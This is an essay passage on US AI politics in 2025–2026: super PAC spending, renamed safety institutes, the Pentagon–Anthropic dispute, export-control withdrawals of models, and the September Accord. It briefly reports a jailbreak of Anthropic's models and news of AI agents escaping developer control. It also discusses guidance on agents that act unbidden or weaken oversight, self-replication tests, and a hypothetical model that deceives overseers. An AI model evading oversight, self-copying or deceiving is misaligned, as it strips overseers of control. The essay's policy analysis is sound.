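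Election spending on AI began in earnest in August 2025, when investors and executives launched the Leading the Future network. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker of technology money, lists $80.8 million in donations to the network. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The network wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. It copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024, and the two share a strategist.

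Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its donation could not be used on elections. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Other staff at Anthropic and a few at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also contributed (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, 2026).

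The public often can't find out who paid for the advertisements. Public First's Democratic and Republican arms had raised about $29 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). About four-fifths came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised this arrangement when the undisclosed sum was at least $5.5 million. Similarly, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

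The two camps differ less than their advertising suggests. Both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they disagree most over preemption, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### The race for New York's 12th district

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Bores, who was running for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him because he had sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First and two other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), bringing the total from all AI groups to about $27 million.

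Bores came a close second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start and was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. No AI network had spent much on Lasher. On election night he told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and then promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores.

The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but his policies survived. The three groups supporting him together spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did. The race is poor evidence of how AI money affects a candidate's chances, because Lasher might well have won if neither side had spent anything.

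### November, and the trouble with win rates

After June the largest network grew cautious. When Sledge published his analysis in late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

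White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, listed twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the vote. Cryptocurrency and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of them, but most of the money spent on that side came from cryptocurrency groups, including $64 million in Ohio. The table shows the nine races in which AI groups spent money, with amounts from White's list.

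| Race | AI money | Outcome for the spender |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Lost |
| | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost |
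| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| | You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
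| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |

Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list, and Public First won two of its three. Party explains these results better than AI policy does, so they don't show that voters preferred the safety side. Democrats won control of Congress, and seven of the eight Republicans whom AI groups backed in these races lost, including the one Public First supported in Alabama. Some of the sums were also tiny for a Senate race, and the $81,000 spent in Kansas probably made no difference.

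These groups will still be able to quote high success rates, because most of the races they enter are never in doubt. Fairshake, for example, boasted of winning about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where its candidate was already the clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, where coin tosses would have picked nine winners on average. About half the money Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

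Spending on a candidate in a safe seat can buy goodwill from someone who is certain to be in Congress next year, but it doesn't show that the donor can decide elections. That distinction matters to a legislator considering whether to defy the donor.

Close primaries are a better test, and their results are mixed. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups often lost in Illinois, according to Fortune (2026). In North Carolina that month, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who led by just over 1,000 votes after the count. According to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), the money probably helped her. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a Leading the Future affiliate helped Chris Gober win a Republican nomination in Texas with an advertisement that called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Few of his voters are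 likely to have known that the race could affect AI regulation.

### Deterrence or backlash?

Industry's money may have worked even in elections it failed to swing, if its main purpose was to influence politicians rather than voters. Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that such spending is meant to give politicians a reason to side with the donors, whatever voters think of AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". On this reading, the $8 million spent against Bores succeeded if it deterred enough other legislators from writing their own versions of the RAISE Act.

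There is some evidence that industry's political money deters legislators from acting on AI. Leicht reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take a stand on AI, and that some candidates refuse to discuss it. But deterrence depends on a reputation for defeating opponents, and that reputation suffered in 2026. Fairshake had claimed credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, but two years later Brown won in Ohio even though the cryptocurrency industry as a whole spent $64 million to stop him. In the Manhattan race, an attack from one AI network brought more than twice as much money from the other side.

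Bores takes the opposite view, telling The Intercept that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had defied the White House, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group announced the total in June and that its organisers credited anger at the industry's attacks on candidates who favour regulation. A defeated candidate and a fundraising group both have reasons to describe events this way, though the group did raise the money.

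The reasons for public anger matter more for the early safety agenda. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called Graham "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. People who object to a data centre because of its electricity use may have no opinion on whether anyone could shut down the models inside it. AI also remained a minor issue for most voters. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

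Deterrence and backlash may affect different people. A legislator who has already sponsored a safety bill has little to gain by retreating, and an attack brings publicity and donors. One who hasn't yet taken a position can avoid the fight by staying silent. If so, AI money would strengthen the existing champions of safety laws while reducing the number of new ones. Researchers could check this in the next Congress by comparing how many new members sponsor frontier safety bills in districts where AI groups spent heavily and in similar districts that they ignored.

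The timing of the state laws also counts against a strong version of the deterrence argument. Newsom signed SB 53 a month after Leading the Future launched, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act when the network was already threatening the bill's sponsor. Industry opposition had probably helped weaken both laws by then, but it did so through governors and negotiations over the text, well before anyone bought an ad in a congressional race.

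### One channel for safety money

The safety side now has rich AI backers of its own, but Leicht thinks it relies too heavily on one network to spend their money. When Anthropic looked for a political group to fund, few were run by experienced operatives, so Public First became the obvious choice. That gave it contacts and a track record, which attracted more money. Leicht fears that donations from newly rich AI company employees will go through the same few groups.

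Opponents can easily attack a single network by describing it as one faction with one set of politics, and they can cancel out its spending with a fraction of the money. A single network also has to keep its allies. The coalition that defeated the moratorium on state laws included unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier models. A politician who favours such a trade is therefore likely to be treated as Trahan was. Leicht would prefer many independent groups, including some that suit national security conservatives or supporters of free markets, even if the groups sometimes fought one another.

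The case for concentrating money is that a bill needs a majority, and that Democrats, the party most likely to pass one, can't easily defy unions and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but doubts that extra millions achieve much once a few politicians are willing to champion the issue. Public First's spending gives some support to his complaint about narrowness. The network has an arm for each party, but about 70% of the two arms' election spending by 1 December went through the Democratic one, much of it for Bores.

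Public First Action's reliance on Anthropic could also create a conflict over state laws. When Anthropic announced its $20 million donation, it said that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Eight months later, Anthropic was circulating a bill that would override some state laws. The two positions are compatible if the bill's safeguards are adequate, but many safety advocates think they aren't. If a member of Congress introduces the revised version, Public First Action will have to decide whether to campaign against its best-known donor's bill.

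## What remains of safety when it becomes national security?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, but six months earlier the US government had taken two of them offline. It used export controls, which are meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreigners. The agreements governments made at the AI summits gave them no comparable power. How much the early safety agenda gained depends on who can now stop a model and for what reasons.

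### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. The British institute's work changed rather little. When it opened in November 2023, it covered weapons and hacking, harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the AI ethics circle lost more from the renaming than the early safety circle did.

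Two months later the institute published RepliBench, a set of loss-of-control tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without human help. The institute also runs the alignment research fund that several AI companies support. It has kept studying systems that go wrong by themselves, which the Center for AI Policy had feared it would ignore under its new name.

The American institute changed more. It started with $10 million and a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and by December 2024 more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium, according to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had told federal agencies to write "super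 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. Bostrom had kept the word for machines far cleverer than any human, but in Washington it now covers all AI.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its mandate to be the AI industry's main point of contact in government. The centre runs voluntary evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses rival countries' systems, resists foreign regulation that would burden American companies, and works for US dominance of international standards. A March 2026 slide in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence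 Update* (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries.

Loss of control is missing from both lists. The word "demonstrable" makes it hard to add, because the early advocates had spent twenty years warning about systems that nobody had built.

In October 2026, however, loss of control returned under another name in joint guidance from CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that either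 break the limits their operator set or weaken human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricked the agent or someone had planted a hidden flaw in the model. A footnote distinguishes control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity, where a computer system is the target.

That is very close to what Karnofsky called an accident risk in 2016. The voluntary guidance advises developers to build ways to cut agents off quickly, to watch for channels through which a model could copy itself, and to notify the government of incidents. A report on a workshop of more than 400 people, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions.

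The most likely reason for the return is that such incidents had started to happen. News reports in 2026 described AI agents getting out of their developers' control, and a risk that has already occurred can be demonstrated. This weakens the prediction that a security agency will always drop the accident half of the early agenda. It may drop accidents while they are hypothetical and take them up again after the first few, which is late if the first serious accident is irreversible.

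### A small centre near the White House

CAISI still has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). AI groups spent more than twice CAISI's annual budget on the Bores primary alone. But the centre's access to models has grown. The original institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

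The centre has had trouble keeping staff, including its leaders. The Trump administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

CAISSI seems to have stopped publishing reports on individual models. The Associated Press's claim that it had "stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The guidance on control incidents came out three weeks before the story, and two weeks after the story NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives people, for example to make a weapon. The latest reports on individual models that NIST lists are on DeepSeek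 V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese. Such reports help American companies compete, but they don't help the American public judge the models it mostly uses.

In the same Associated Press story, from 8 November, two former officials said that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before that, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both to help manage the centre. If these accounts are right, White House influence dates from about April, when the centre lost its new director.

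Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it prominence and money. CAISSI had little formal independence to lose, because it belongs to a department whose secretary the president appoints, and the British institute also sits inside a ministry. Publishing findings protects such a body better than its position in government does, since a minister who ignores a published warning has to explain why. The Associated Press compared CAISSI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which shares its data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI sets no binding standards, and without reports on American models the public can't tell whether anyone acts on its tests.

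### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The first big confrontation of 2026 was over what the armed forces could do with AI. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February the company refused to loosen those restrictions. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Anthropic went to court, and the case was still going on in the summer.

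The government held that it should be free to use AI for all lawful purposes, and it proposed contract terms to that effect for every AI supplier, as the law firm HSF Kramer describes. A serious argument for this position is that voters can remove a government that fights badly or spies on them, but not a software supplier. Anthropic's side of the argument is that a developer may know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable to choose targets, and that the law is a weak limit because it doesn't forbid autonomous weapons.

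In practice, the Pentagon decided the matter. Its standard for using the models, lawfulness, was at least public. Its standard for labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk was much less clear, since the term normally means a supplier that an enemy could exploit, and this dispute was over contract terms. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

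The military still wants AI it can control, and the dispute with Anthropic was about who would control it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a memorandum Trump issued on 5 June, which requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Alignment researchers could have used the same words to describe their own goals.

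### Mythos and the June order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that it found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. The company judged it too dangerous to release publicly and gave access only to a few dozen cybersecurity firms, large technology companies and the US government, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic made this decision alone, and no public rule required it to hold back. Early safety advocates had asked developers for this kind of caution, but a less careful company with the same model could legally have sold it to everyone.

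Mythos prompted the government to act. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a staged review. First, several agencies develop a secret benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developers and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

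An earlier version of the order had a 90-day window. According to the R Street Institute, Trump dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China, the same argument companies had used against state laws. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House argues for the order by saying that government should work with innovators instead of regulating them from above, so that "the best and safest tech is deployed rapidly".

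Biden's 2023 order singled out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control as dangers. The 2026 test covers only cyberattacks. A model that deceived its overseers but was a mediocre hacker would not qualify for review. In practice, a hacking score probably catches most of the models that are dangerous in other ways, because the most capable models tend to be good at many things. But officials who have a model for 30 days to study its hacking have no instruction to look for deception. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees the new order as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

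Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the NSA, an intelligence agency, now has the role that a civilian standards body might have had. NIST is only consulted. Developers may not know in advance whether their model meets the secret threshold, and the public has no chance to comment on it. Foreign companies may also hesitate to give a model to a US intelligence agency.

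Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, companies could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worry the agency. That argument covers the test questions, but not how long a review takes, who sees the model, or how a company can contest a decision. The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept the whole document secret. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to release it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

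### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Ten days after the order, late on Friday 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling the company to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, was essentially Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

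The government has not published the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Anthropic said the concern was a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses involved were minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely authority as a 2018 law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product.

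There are good reasons to doubt that the directive made anyone safer. The R Street Institute reports that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online. An American user could have passed Fable's answers to anyone abroad. A cybersecurity researcher who had read the findings behind the complaint thought they showed only the sort of questions that defenders of computer systems ask. If the jailbreak was serious, withdrawing the models until Anthropic fixed it was the right response, but outsiders can't tell whether it was serious because the evidence is secret.

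Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, which had been unavailable to the public for 18 days. HSF Kramer notes that the company had shown the government the model before release and had worked with officials to reduce its risks, so cooperation had not protected it. Earlier in June, Amodei had published a letter calling for regulation that could block unsafe releases, and Anthropic became the first company to face something similar.

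On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. No statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait. The officials involved worked on cybersecurity and technology policy, and the standard they applied is unknown.

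The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June review is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank leans Democratic, but the right-leaning R Street Institute reached much the same conclusion, calling the directive the compulsory approval system that Trump's order had ruled out, with even less process. This seems to describe June accurately, but it is harder to know whether it still holds for routine releases while the framework is secret.

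These two cases are the clearest sign so far that government concern about AI's dangers can affect decisions about frontier models. Officials imposed the short delays because of concerns about hacking and foreign access. There is no sign that officials tested whether either model would obey its operators.

### The September Accord

By September the news was about AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 29 September he signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among its terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."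 *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that the signatories called the accord "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it, and that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

California's SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, the largest developers voluntarily accepted outside auditors at the request of President Trump, who had revoked Biden's safety order. Safety advocates had wanted such audits for years, but they had also wanted the law to require them.

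A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the Accord. Its leader is again an intelligence official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own organisation to write safety and security standards. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

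The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This order is awkward because each company will choose its auditor a month before anyone has settled what the auditor must check. In early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. Unlike the June framework, the Accord is public, but until the standards appear, the companies largely decide what satisfies it.

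### Powers gained, safeguards missing

The table sets the position in early December 2026 against four aims of the early safety agenda.

| Aim | What the United States has gained | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Government access to models from the leading American companies | A legal duty to take part, and a threshold that covers more than hacking |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | Two models offline for 18 days, and a third held back for 12 | Published criteria, stated reasons and a clear way to appeal |
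| Independent scrutiny | A promise by six companies to hire outside auditors | Auditors whom the companies don't choose, and a testing centre at a distance from the White House |
| Cooperation between rivals | Joint testing and guidance with Britain and other friendly countries | Any arrangement with China |

The new powers are furthest from the early agenda in the last row. Friendly governments still cooperate. CAISSI's predecessor ran a joint exercise with the British institute and helped write guidance through an international network of similar bodies, but China was not a founding member of that network. Under its mandate, CAISSI treats China as an adversary to assess and outcompete. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations listed dialogue with China as a priority for the new Force, but the Accord is between the US government and American companies.

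In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, a safety rule that binds only the leading team can make a disaster more likely, because a less careful rival can overtake that team. A 30-day review is probably too short to have that effect. The June directive may do more harm in the long run, because it showed every foreign customer that Washington could switch off American AI within hours and without explanation. The R Street Institute expects other countries to respond by building or buying alternatives, which could add competitors to the race, and in the model more competitors increased the danger.

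### Does security carry safety or replace it?

People who welcome these measures can point out that milder methods had already failed. Companies signed commitments in Seoul, experts wrote long reports, and the bans on unreasonably dangerous releases passed by legislators in California and New York never took effect. Security officials, by contrast, already had legal powers, secure computers, hacking experts, and the president's attention. They also have support in both parties, which Leicht thought safety advocates lacked. On this view, it matters little that the officials began with hacking. Once a government has people who test models and a habit of delaying releases, it can address other dangers too, and the October guidance on control incidents suggests that this has started.

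The opposite view is that the state has adopted the early agenda's urgency without its purpose. By the end of June all the signs of securitisation were present: secret testing, decisions that bypassed Congress, and national security treated as sufficient justification. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute. The later request to OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, counts against revenge as the whole explanation. However, OpenAI received a much gentler version of the same treatment.

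These powers are easy to abuse, even if nobody has abused them yet. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names its own party a trusted partner before an election, or holds back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It also fears that officials could demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. These cases are hypothetical, but secret rules would keep outsiders from finding out about real ones.

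The 2026 measures also raise a danger that the first advocates took seriously. Bostrom worried about a superintelligence that served only whoever commissioned it, and the Asilomar signatories about one that benefited a single state. A government that sees the best models first, chooses who else gets them and punishes a supplier for limiting their use has moved towards what they feared, and it could do so even if the AI were perfectly controllable. Preventing loss of control over AI is a separate aim from preventing one group from having too much control, and the measures may serve the first at the expense of the second.

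Most of the disagreement is about how to limit the power to halt models, rather than whether it should exist. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make the power temporary and to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional veto. These limits would keep most of the enforcement power that security officials have brought, but would slow them down somewhat. The delay could matter if a model were already copying itself to other computers, although courts can review an emergency order after it takes effect.

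The January standards will be an early test of how much of the safety agenda survives as national security policy. If they require companies to report control incidents and allow auditors to publish their findings, they will achieve something that the summits did not. But a developer could meet standards that cover only hackers and foreign access without reliably controlling its model.

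## Did safety advocates help to bring power politics in?

Members of the early safety circle argued for years that advanced AI might decide who holds power in the world, because they saw this as a reason for caution. Governments therefore did not have to work it out for themselves, and some critics now hold those members partly responsible for the rivalry that followed.

### The dilemma over publicity

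Anyone who wants a government to take AI seriously has to explain how powerful the technology could become. An official may then decide that countries should develop it slowly and together, or that their own country should get it first. To choose caution, the official has to believe both that AI could bring decisive power and that its makers could lose control of it. Believing only the first favours a race, and the first is easier to accept because there are many precedents for technologies winning wars and none for a machine taking over.

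Safety advocates saw early that a race could lead developers to neglect safety. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, wrote up a workshop on this problem in which Jaan Tallinn took part. At an effective altruism conference in 2017, Dafoe predicted that AI would transform international politics and called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy". His audience cared about safety, but the transcript was published, so governments more interested in strategy could also read it.

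The fullest early treatment is Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that telling the world what AI could do would help societies prepare, but might also make a race worse. He did not settle whether such information should therefore go only to trusted audiences. Some people might prefer that, but others would object that the subject was too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

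### What early writers expected

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the publication of code and scientific results. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a developer needs six months to add and test controls after the rest of its AI works. With a year's lead it can do this and stay ahead, but with a month's lead it would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

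The field did become crowded, though openness was only one cause. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic remained close rivals even after they stopped publishing the details of their best models. Openness explains more about the developers that trail them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, about three months behind the best closed ones. Bostrom's fear about pausing also looks well founded. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision its critics raise in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

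Bostrom also expected governments to find it easier to nationalise AI projects if they could see what the projects could do. No government has nationalised a leading AI company, but American officials took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Anthropic had cooperated with the officials before releasing the models.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, worried more about language, warning that talk of a race, like a race itself, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or raise the risk of conflict. Their warning about governance came true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 often invoked competition between countries, and that several senators adopted their link between unhindered AI development and American values. On a website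 paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Most of the people who said the United States was in an AI race with China stood to gain from saying so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now thinks that people tied to the United States constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

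*AI Nationalism* (2018), by the investor Ian Hogarth, was mainly about states. Hogarth, who later chaired the British government's AI task force, predicted an arms race in which governments would protect national champions and block foreign takeovers. He identified semiconductors as China's weakest point and expected leading laboratories to publish less. All of this was broadly right. He also expected the US government to spare Google and Amazon from antitrust action to keep them strong against China, but it sued Google in 2020 and Amazon in 2023. He expected public spending on AI to grow enormously, perhaps towards the size of defence budgets, but companies supplied most of the money.

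Hogarth's timeline suggests that demonstrations of AI alarmed governments more than warnings such as Bostrom's did. Sixty million people watched DeepMind's AlphaGo program play the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and people in China's military began holding workshops on what the match meant for command. The next year, China announced that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Laboratories founded for safety

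DeepMind, which made AlphaGo, had links to the safety circle. Shane Legg, a co-founder, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Tallinn was an early investor. Scientific ambition motivated the founders at least as much as safety did. Google bought the company in 2014 for £400 million.

Distrust of Google then helped create OpenAI. In a May 2015 email that later became evidence in court, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk publicly gave a related reason, that no small group could use AI to dominate the rest if everybody had it. Safety researchers disagreed about this defence from the start, as Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI*. Some feared concentrated power, and others feared giving everyone a dangerous technology.

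Several OpenAI researchers, in turn alarmed by how fast their company was moving, left to found Anthropic in 2021. So each attempt to correct an untrustworthy leader had added a competitor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to human-level AI is mostly among American companies. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety.

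The sharpest version of this charge came two months later, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the campaign, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest share offering ever.

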